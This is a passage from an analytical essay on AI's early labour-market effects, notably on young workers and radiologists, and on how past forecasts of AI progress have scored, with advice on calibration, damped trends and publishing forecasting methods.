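The clearest signs of an effect on jobs are among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

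Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive because the gap shrinks when they account for education and some of the trends began before generative AI. The 19% is therefore not an estimate of jobs that AI has destroyed. The gap is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. A Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, uses government records and finds that early-career employment fell by 12% in the most exposed combinations of industry and state over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release.

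That second source makes a real decline more believable, but the timing of the decline is puzzling. Hiring fell right after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when few firms had put AI to serious use. Some employers may have held back in anticipation of AI, but higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also hit technology jobs around then. The gap has widened steadily since 2025, which fits AI's spread better than the early fall does. AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring, but the data don't yet show by how much.

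### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because within five years, or ten at most, AI would read scans better than they could. Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more active radiologists, according to an economist interviewed in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and employers had 7,469 open positions in May 2026. Hinton has since said that his prediction was only about image analysis.

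The forecast was partly right, and early, about capability on narrow tests. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, as Mousa recounts in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. US regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models. The forecast failed at the later stages, and Mousa explains why for each one.

The products were less useful than their test results suggested. Most models detect only a single finding in a single type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a day's work. Accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from a hospital whose data the developer didn't use. There were also legal and financial obstacles to adoption. Regulators set much stricter requirements for software that works without a doctor, and many malpractice insurers won't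 cover it. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

Adoption alone doesn't guarantee a benefit either, so a correct forecast of adoption can still lead to a wrong forecast of its effects. US regulators approved an earlier kind of computer-aided detection for mammograms (breast X-rays) in 1998, after it had done well in trials, and Medicare soon paid doctors extra to use it. By 2010, clinicians were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. Yet a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software carried out 20% more biopsies without finding more cancers.

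Modern AI has done much better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of nearly 106,000 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI decided whether a scan needed one reader or two and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. It also cut the reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the uncertainty range runs from 35% less common to 18% more common, so the difference could be due to chance.

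The trial also shows a delay that better AI can't remove. Women joined between April 2021 and December 2022, and the researchers then had to wait up to two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. The results came out in January 2026, when the software they tested was at least three years old.

The bottleneck formula helps to explain why such gains haven't reduced the number of radiologists. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI cut the time for all of that reading by 44%, it would free 16% of their working time. A rise of about 19% in demand for scans would then keep all of them busy, provided their other work grew in proportion. If AI did all the reading, demand would have to rise by 56%. There is a precedent for a rise that large. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, scans became quicker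 to read, and the number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

The 44% saving is probably too high for the United States, because much of it came from dropping the second reader in Sweden, and many US mammograms have only one. Some tools even add work. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that radiologists have to check every detection to find the false ones.

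The 36% may be too low. One reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images. If AI read images instantly, a radiologist who spends 90% of the day reading them would produce ten times as much, and demand is unlikely to grow that much. The reader also thought that regulation and payment rules had protected radiologists more than rising demand had, and that software developers, who lack such protection, should expect a different outcome.

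Mousa and Narayanan also disagree about how much of the failure lay in the technology. Mousa gives considerable weight to poor performance in hospitals, while Narayanan concludes in his slides that the profession's expected growth doesn't seem to depend on anything radiologists do better than AI. Better models could still cut the number of radiologists if Mousa is right, but they would change much less if Narayanan is.

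Shortages elsewhere in imaging add little to this. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, report that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists than is normal for a labour market of its size. But technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton's prediction was about the doctors who read the images. O'Donnell and Jones also worry that AI will absorb the routine work that beginners learn from, which is closer to what the payroll data suggest about young workers.

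### When effects could come faster

AI is already spreading much faster than electricity did. On roughly comparable measures, electric motors took nearly two decades to approach 5% of factory power, while AI may have reached 3.5% of working hours within a few years of ChatGPT's release. Revenue has grown quickly too. Carollo and colleagues report that companies building AI models already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. Payment is stronger evidence of adoption than a survey answer, though firms can also pay for tools that don't benefit them.

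AI might also lower the cost of adopting it. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, an AI agent can connect old databases, rewrite outdated software and train staff. An agent that was capable enough could use the same email, documents and programs as a human employee, so the firm would have little to reorganise. The evidence so far is mixed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI barely helped with old code, which is where many firms most need it. An agent also can't make an insurer accept liability or a legislature change a payment rule. Adoption costs will therefore probably fall fastest in lightly regulated work on computers.

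Some effects need hardly any diffusion. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), OpenAI published a solution that month to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Only one company had to run the agents. A cyberattack similarly requires only the attacker to use AI. AI companies can also use new models in their own research before selling them, which is how Anthropic could speed up its work while most firms hardly used AI.

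A forecaster can therefore judge how long an effect will take by asking who would have to change what they do before it could happen. For AI to replace radiologists, regulators, insurers, hospitals and patients, among others, would have to change. For a mathematical proof, only a handful of people would, though turning the mathematics into better aircraft or weather forecasts would involve most of the usual delays. This also qualifies Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise at deployment. The claim is true if deployment includes use inside an AI company, but a dangerous failure there could happen long before surveys or productivity figures showed anything unusual.

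### Reading weak AI into small effects

The opposite mistake is to conclude from AI's small economic effects that the models can't do much. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this reasoning, even though it might seem to support their thesis. The thesis is about the steps between capability and its effects, and it allows for very capable models. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, the two warned that readers who found the thesis more convincing as a result might have misunderstood it.

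Narayanan's figures for working hours show how little the productivity statistics can reveal about capability at this stage. Compare an AI that saves a quarter of the time in which people use it with a much stronger one that saves three-quarters:

| Share of working hours with AI | Weaker AI saves | Stronger AI saves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% of all hours | 0.4% of all hours |
| 3.5% | 0.9% of all hours | 2.6% of all hours |

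The stronger AI with low use saves less than half as much as the weaker AI with high use. Someone who sees only the national total can't tell whether savings are low because the model is weak or because it is little used.

Code has the same problem. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised developers' output by only 3.6%. The AI could clearly write usable functions, but most of them presumably replaced functions that people would have written themselves, and the time saved was either small or went into other work.

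A technology's share of the economy can be a poor guide to its importance, even after it has spread everywhere. The economist Diane Coyle notes in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that an hour of good reading light took three hours of labour to pay for in the mid-19th century and under half a second in the late 20th. Electricity generation is now only about 2% of the UK's GDP, although almost everything else in the economy depends on it. If AI becomes as cheap, spending on it could be a similarly small share of GDP.

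## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

The target dates of many AI forecasts have now passed. Most forecasts of capability underestimated progress, while most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little visible effect on GDP and employment by 2026.

### Calibration and the Brier score

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

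Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to an event that happens and 30% to one that doesn't. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, and their average, the Brier score, is 0.05. If the second forecast had also been 90%, its squared error would have been 0.81 and the Brier score a much worse 0.41.

It takes many questions to check whether forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If the right probability is always 70%, a forecaster who always says 60% has an average Brier score only 0.01 worse than one who always says 70%, and it takes about 340 independent questions for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

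For quantities, forecasters can give ranges instead. Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and a well-calibrated reader's intervals should contain about 27 of the answers. A plain count of correct predictions is harder to interpret. The State of AI Report, an annual review, made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025 and graded 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Without probabilities, we can't tell whether this is an impressive record on bold predictions or a poor one on safe predictions.

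### What expert panels expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The experts gave four AI outcomes, including a gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. The same participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't cautious about all technology.

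The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three rounds, with 339 experts. The table compares three of the panel's forecasts with the results. FrontierMath consists of mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student days, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of difficult programming problems.

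| Question | When asked | Median forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by end of 2030 | June–November 2025 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | November–December 2025 | Experts 14% | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |

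The FrontierMath result comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), in which the writer Benjamin Todd compared many forecasts with outcomes. Superforecasters were no closer on the first two benchmarks. Murphy and colleagues found that superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts overall. Todd's own forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 was well above the average in all three groups.

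The LiveCodeBench Pro result is less dramatic than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems. A reader pointed out that there were only 15 problems, so the model solved five, and a score of 14% would have meant solving about two. The question also counts the best score on any quarter's set, so one easy set can raise the final answer. Todd gives an even higher score, 53% by the end of 2025.

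The time-horizon question shows more clearly how people extrapolated. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The experts forecast 3.4 hours by the end of December, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as the long-run trend. Extrapolating METR's trend for models since 2023, published in January, would have given nearly six hours. Before the survey closed, METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a horizon almost as long as the experts' year-end forecast.

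The same experts did not expect an eight-hour horizon at 80% success until 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, or less than nine months at the old pace, but they allowed at least three years. They therefore seem to have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. Superforecasters expected the eight-hour horizon by 2028 and the public by 2037. The superforecasters had been more cautious than the experts in 2022, but they now expected faster progress.

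### Forecasts for 2025

An AI Digest survey of 421 participants gives a fairer picture because every question had the same deadline, the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results. The last column converts the errors into log-odds, so that an error of a few points counts for more near the top of the scale than in the middle.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Error in log-odds |
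|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 0.03 too low |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 0.57 too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 1.03 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 0.55 too high |

On RE-Bench, METR's research-engineering test, the median forecast of 1.1 was also close to the result, 1.13. These forecasters leaned towards caution, but much less than the LEAP panel. They were far from typical, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That half did no better on the benchmarks than the others.

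Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models in several areas. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. The medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, but three decisions by one company are far too few to judge calibration.

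Some groups of forecasters greatly overestimated progress. In Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median forecast from 15 people was 65.7%, but the actual best score was 40.7%. In Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025), 14 forecasters expected a score of 64.6% before 2026 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in more than 100 subjects. The top score on the exam makers' leaderboard was still 38.3% on 2 February 2026, according to Good Judgment Open (2026), although the test conditions may have differed. Both groups were small, but they show that people who follow AI closely can also overestimate progress.

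### The mathematics surprise

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about future milestones. Todd reports that their median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, was about 2054. OpenAI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

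LEAP's experts were closer but still far off. Their median forecast was a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. A 10% forecast for something that happens has a squared error of 0.81. Todd, who is far more bullish than most forecasters, had said 7%.

Todd gives two reasons for this mistake: FrontierMath scores rose faster than he expected, and the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new results was smaller. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case. Proofs can be checked, so mathematical research resembles a benchmark more than most other work does. This faster-than-expected progress is therefore weaker evidence about work that depends on judgement.

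Murphy and colleagues found that panellists who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 Hassabis said that the company and its partners in mathematics were about 12 to 18 months from solving one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which turned out to be Navier–Stokes. Panellists who gave low probabilities mostly ignored his statement or distrusted company announcements. A different company produced the solution 20 months after he spoke.

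### Cotra and Greenblatt

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. The forecast looked much too low within weeks, when METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra guessed that the year would end above 100 hours.

METR's November figure of 27 hours makes the January forecast look very good and the March guess much too high. The comparison isn't exact because the new tasks were harder than the old ones, but Cotra probably overcorrected. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was noisy, as Cotra said at the time. There was also other evidence: the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, but only four reliably.

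Ryan Greenblatt instead came to expect slower progress. At the start of 2025, he thought progress might be very fast, with a 50% horizon of perhaps eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached only two hours and 17 minutes. In response, he cut his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and predicted that the horizon would double about every 170 days for the next two years.

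Starting from GPT-5's horizon, that trend gives 15 to 16 hours by late November 2026, and METR found 27 hours. If we ignore the change of tasks, the doubling time was about 132 days, almost the same as the 135 days he had measured for 2025. He was right that the eight-hour models hadn't arrived, but wrong to expect the pace to slow. The 2029 forecast hasn't been resolved yet.

Others made similar revisions. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In the spring, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier, and Lifland and colleagues did so again in November.

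### How fast events have followed AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario without probabilities for each event, so it has no Brier score. Its authors grade it by pace, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading company valued at $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, about six months after publication, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

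In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was moving at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. AI 2027 forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Its forecast of $18 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly too low, as the actual figure reached about $20 billion. In August, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%.

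Part of that rise came from the group dropping the old benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench one, from the calculation, rather than from faster progress. The score also depends on how the predictions are averaged. In the first assessment, averaging all 15 predictions equally gave 75%, but seven of them were about compute, so the group preferred to average by category. The time-horizon result depends on which curve counts as the prediction. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a correct simulation from the original model, but 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph the group had published.

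The scenario was also wrong about politics and public opinion. China's government hasn't merged the country's AI projects as it does in the story, and the share of people who name AI as a major concern has grown much less than predicted. Todd still considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, which is fair for its technical predictions, since they ran somewhat too fast but were closer than most of the cautious forecasts.

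### Company leaders' dates

Heads of AI companies have often predicted that AI would reach milestones sooner than it did. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks three of their predictions for 2025 as missed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk of xAI that it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce. The ledger covers the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average, and Altman's is so vague that a more generous grader could have marked it correct.

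Other forecasts can be checked soon. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls this the only official timeline from any AI company and argues that it probably won't come true.

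Todd thinks the leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that readers should have assumed anything promised in six months would take six to 18. But a rule that allows up to three times the stated period is hard to prove wrong. Applied to Anthropic's prediction, it allows any date up to early 2031. The rule does suggest that leaders judged the direction and rough speed of progress better than the year, and on mathematics Hassabis's date was far closer than the researchers' median.

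### Jobs, output and revenue

Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and national statistics show none. They were right, but this was easy to predict. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy in 2030 and someone who expects it to take until 2060 would both have predicted little change by 2026, so we can't use the result to judge which of them is right. A harder test will be the forecast by LEAP's experts that white-collar employment will grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued.

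The forecasters were right about the economy as a whole, but they underestimated how quickly people would start using AI and paying for it. AI Digest's participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Superforecasters later expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, but the two had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* had its largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. AI also assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most panellists had predicted 4%.

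An analysis from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Forecasters were therefore underestimating benchmark progress before the latest speed-up, but they have since gone from overestimating economic measures to underestimating them.

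### How much the errors prove

These comparisons exaggerate how often forecasters underestimated progress, because many of the deadlines haven't passed. Once a model scores 94% on FrontierMath, a forecast of 75% by 2030 is already too low, but a forecast that was too high can't be proven wrong until the end of 2030. AI Digest's survey doesn't have this problem, and its benchmark forecasts included both overestimates and underestimates.

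The results are also correlated because the same few models set the records on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks. One good year for those models therefore makes every cautious forecast wrong at once. Eight independent forecasts that were each equally likely to be too high or too low would all be too low once in 256 times, but if all eight depend on a single speed-up, they would all be too low half the time.

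The record also depends on which questions people choose. They tend to prefer benchmarks on which current models do badly, since those leave room for progress, and developers then work to raise those scores. A panel that answered questions about robots, legal work or nursing might have a different record. Todd, whose article argues that almost everyone underestimated the pace of progress, selected many of the comparisons above and took part in LEAP. He lists his own errors, including two LEAP forecasts that were much too low, and his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high. These limits don't reverse the finding on mathematics or time horizons, but the claim about "almost everyone" covers only a narrow set of questions over about 18 months.

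A good short-term record also doesn't show whose long-term views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions to resolve and their estimates of the risk that AI or other threats pose to humanity by 2100.

### Would extrapolation have done better?

On those 38 questions, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events, which suit simple rules, so this isn't a fair test of forecasts about AI alone.

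If recent growth in time horizons continues, even extrapolating the slower long-run trend would have given a more accurate date for eight-hour tasks than the experts did, though growth has been faster than that trend. Todd explains that many of his early forecasts fell halfway between the long-run trend and a faster one because it was unclear in early 2025 which would continue. A forecast halfway between them matches neither trend: over 21 months, the horizon grows 8-fold if it doubles every seven months and 38-fold if it doubles every four, while the midpoint of 5.5 months gives 14-fold growth.

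The fastest of METR's three January trends, the one for models since 2024, would also have failed, overshooting the November measurement more than threefold. The trend since 2023 overshot it by much less, and the trend since 2019 fell short. The results favour extrapolation over the panels' intuition, and a faster trend over the long-run one, but we know which trend was best only in hindsight.

The choice of data can change a forecast a lot. On FrontierMath, the best score was 2% in late 2024 and 40.7% a year later. A straight line in log-odds through those two points reaches 91% in September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But OpenAI announced a score of 24% for its o3 model while AI Digest's survey was still open, and a line that starts from 24% instead of 2% reaches only 55%.

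## Standards for a sound forecast

Many of the forecasts that did badly were also hard to learn from, because they were too vague to score or gave no probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026) surveys the field for the research organisation RAND. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It found that small teams build the influential forecasting models, that hardly anyone independently replicates or stress-tests them, and that no validated model links AI capabilities to their effects on society. The survey isn't a systematic review, and language models drafted most of its text under the researchers' direction, but the gaps it lists match the failures described so far.

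### Define the event so that strangers would agree

People who disagree about AI should be able to look at the same evidence later and agree on whether a forecast came true. A forecast therefore needs a measure, a source for it, a threshold and a deadline. It also needs a rule for how to judge it if the source changes the measure, as METR did twice in 2026.

A forecast's date can depend more on how the milestone is defined than on the evidence. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a question without changing the definition can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

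A drawback of precise events is that they are narrower than the ones people care about. The forecasting site Metaculus can settle its AGI questions because it uses concrete criteria, but these are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI, which probably makes the forecast dates earlier. Several narrow questions are usually better than one broad one, though they take more work to write and read.

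### Keep three kinds of uncertainty apart

A forecast can be wrong because the measurements are off, because the curve has a different shape than assumed, or because the causes of the trend change. METR estimated some of the measurement error in March 2026. It found that the choice of tasks can often move a model's time horizon by a factor of two in either direction, and that other reasonable ways of relating success to task length lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

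If a trend doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of two shifts the forecast date by 3.6 months, however far off the target is. Uncertainty about the curve grows the further ahead one forecasts, as Moss's competing forecasts show. A change in the causes of the trend, such as a fall in spending on chips, might have no effect for a year and then outweigh everything else.

Separating the three kinds of uncertainty shows what would improve the forecast. More tasks reduce measurement error, but they don't help predict what investors will do. The drawback is that the forecaster has to publish a judgement that looks weaker than the statistics beside it, because nobody can calculate the third kind from past data.

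### How quickly errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far trend forecasts of technology usually miss. They used historical costs for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. From each past date, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only data from the few years before it, which gave them more than 6,000 forecasts to check against the actual costs.

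Their model is a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. After a bad year, progress continues from the new level and doesn't return to the old line, so shocks accumulate. A forecast τ years ahead, based on m years of data, has an error variance of

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from estimating the slope with limited data, since any error in the slope throws the forecast off further with each year ahead. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back.

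METR's record from 2019 to 2026 covers a little over seven years, in which the horizon doubled about twice a year on average. Suppose a typical year departs from that average by one doubling, so that K is one doubling:

| With seven years of data | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Future shocks, τ | 1 | 3 |
| Error in the slope, τ²/7 | 0.14 | 1.29 |
| Total variance | 1.14 | 4.29 |
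| Standard error | 1.07 doublings | 2.07 doublings |
| As a factor | 2.1 | 4.2 |

The standard error of a three-year forecast is nearly twice that of a one-year forecast. About a third of three-year forecasts should miss by more than a factor of four in either direction. At two doublings a year, a factor of four is an error of about one year in the date.

These figures are probably too small for AI. Farmer and Lafond found squared errors about twice as large as the formula predicts, because a good or bad year tends to affect the next one. Estimating K from the same seven years multiplies the expected squared error by another 1.5. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. If that relation held for AI, K would be about one and a half doublings, and a typical three-year forecast would be off by a factor of nearly nine.

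That last step is an extrapolation. The fastest technology in the data, DNA sequencing, halved in cost about every ten months, which is slower than METR's horizon has grown. The data also measure costs rather than abilities, and the researchers dropped 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, so the results are a poor guide to how often progress never starts. The formula gives a good minimum width for a forecast range, but no reason to prefer a particular slope.

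Plotting a trend against something other than time may not improve the forecast much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. The two usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. AI forecasts based on dates and on computing power may likewise share their errors, so a forecaster who treats their agreement as independent confirmation can end up counting the same evidence twice.

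### Test several curves on data they haven't seen

A flexible curve can match the past and still predict badly. In the March analysis, METR tried about a dozen ways of relating success to task length. It tested each one by leaving a family of tasks out of the calculation and then predicting the results on that family. The best version gave every AI model the same slope, so it had fewer parameters than METR's own method. Nguyen and Fithian later found that this version beat METR's on 11 of 12 scores.

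Forecasts over time need a similar test on later models, and the curves tested should include simple baselines such as "no change" and "the same trend as before." AI's short record limits this test. Holding out the last two years of data removes most of the evidence about the current pace, and the curve that predicts best six months ahead may still be a poor guide to 2035.

### Damped trends

One of the rivals should be a damped trend, in which forecast growth shrinks a little every year. After h years the forecast is

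current level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × current yearly growth,

where φ lies between 0 and 1. With φ at 0.8, growth is 80% of its current rate in the first year, 64% in the second and 51% in the third.

Gardner and McKenzie tested this in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985) on 1,001 business, economic and population series, fitting φ to each one. The average error fell from 18.1% with ordinary straight-line trends to 16.2%. The improvement was 0.4 percentage points one step ahead and 3.1 points 18 steps ahead.

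Later competitions gave similar results. *Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2009) reports that the fitted model included some damping in 70% to 84% of the 3,003 series from the M3 competition, depending on the starting values. The Theta method, a simple statistical technique, won that competition, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field. *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) explains that this method extends only half of the fitted trend, and lists damping first among five principles drawn from M4, which had 100,000 series. *A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods*, from the OTexts online textbook, leaves out exponential trends because they do poorly in general use.

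Starting from METR's 27 hours in November 2026 and 3.6 months per doubling, and applying the damping to the number of doublings, we get these dates:

| Trend | Horizon of one working month | Horizon of one working year |
|---|---|---|
| Undamped | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| Damped, φ = 0.8 | November 2027 | September 2029 |
| Halved | June 2028 | August 2030 |

A good reason not to damp AI trends heavily is that damping helps most when a trend is erratic, and METR's has been unusually strong. In a smaller sample that Gardner and McKenzie examined, most of the yearly series had strong trends. The method damped only about a fifth of them, and accuracy didn't improve. But that sample had only 20 yearly series, and in M3 the method damped more than half of the yearly series to some degree.

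The past year offers a test of damping on AI. Without damping, METR's January trend for models since 2023 pointed to a time horizon of 37 hours by late November. Damping with φ at 0.8 would have given 25 hours, and halving the growth rate would have given 14. METR measured 27 hours. This is a single case, the tasks changed in between, and 0.8 is only an illustrative value, but the result favours mild damping over halving. The expert panel that expected progress to slow sharply after 2026 was in effect damping heavily, and so far that has been a mistake.

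### Publish enough for others to find the mistakes

A forecaster should publish the data and code so that others can check them for errors. Titotal could find the faults in the AI 2027 model only because its builders had released their code. Until March 2026, METR's code contained an unnecessary term that made the fitted curves too shallow, and METR found that correcting the error lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A forecaster should also show how much the answer changes with each input, since readers may accept the method but disagree with one of its numbers.

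Forecasters should also disclose who paid for their evidence and who saw it in advance. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

Public benchmark tasks can end up in training data. A benchmark's makers can instead keep the tasks private and release the results for each one. Outsiders can then check the statistics but not the quality of the tasks.

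### Say what kind of date it is

A forecast of a single year can be a mode, a median or a conditional forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 10% to 2030, and spreads the remaining 43% thinly over later years and the possibility that it never happens. The mode, or most likely year, is 2027. The median is 2030, the year when the cumulative probability passes 50%. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was a mode.

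A forecast can mislead readers who overlook its conditions. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts for 2027 apply only if nobody deliberately slows development. If an event has a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and a slowdown has a 30% chance, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. A forecaster with these estimates would call the event more likely than not only when assuming no slowdown.

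Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because decision-makers need to know how a policy would change the outcome. Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, began as an observation and became a target that the industry planned around. But nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never occurs, so forecasters should also give an unconditional one.

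### Name in advance what would change the forecast

A forecaster who decides what a result means only after seeing it can explain almost anything away. Sarma and colleagues suggest fixed milestones for reconsidering long timelines, such as AI completing software projects on its own that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. They warn against making policy responses automatic, because AI has already passed thresholds that once seemed remarkable without any dramatic change in policy.

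The trigger should be larger than ordinary noise. If K is one doubling, a horizon twice as long as expected after one year is a normal result and justifies only a modest revision. In March 2026, Cotra seems to have revised too much after one noisy estimate. Ignoring failures is also a mistake. Castle and colleagues recommend updating estimates especially after a forecast fails, since the trend itself may have changed. A forecaster who names triggers early risks picking the wrong indicator and feeling bound by it.

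### Keep score

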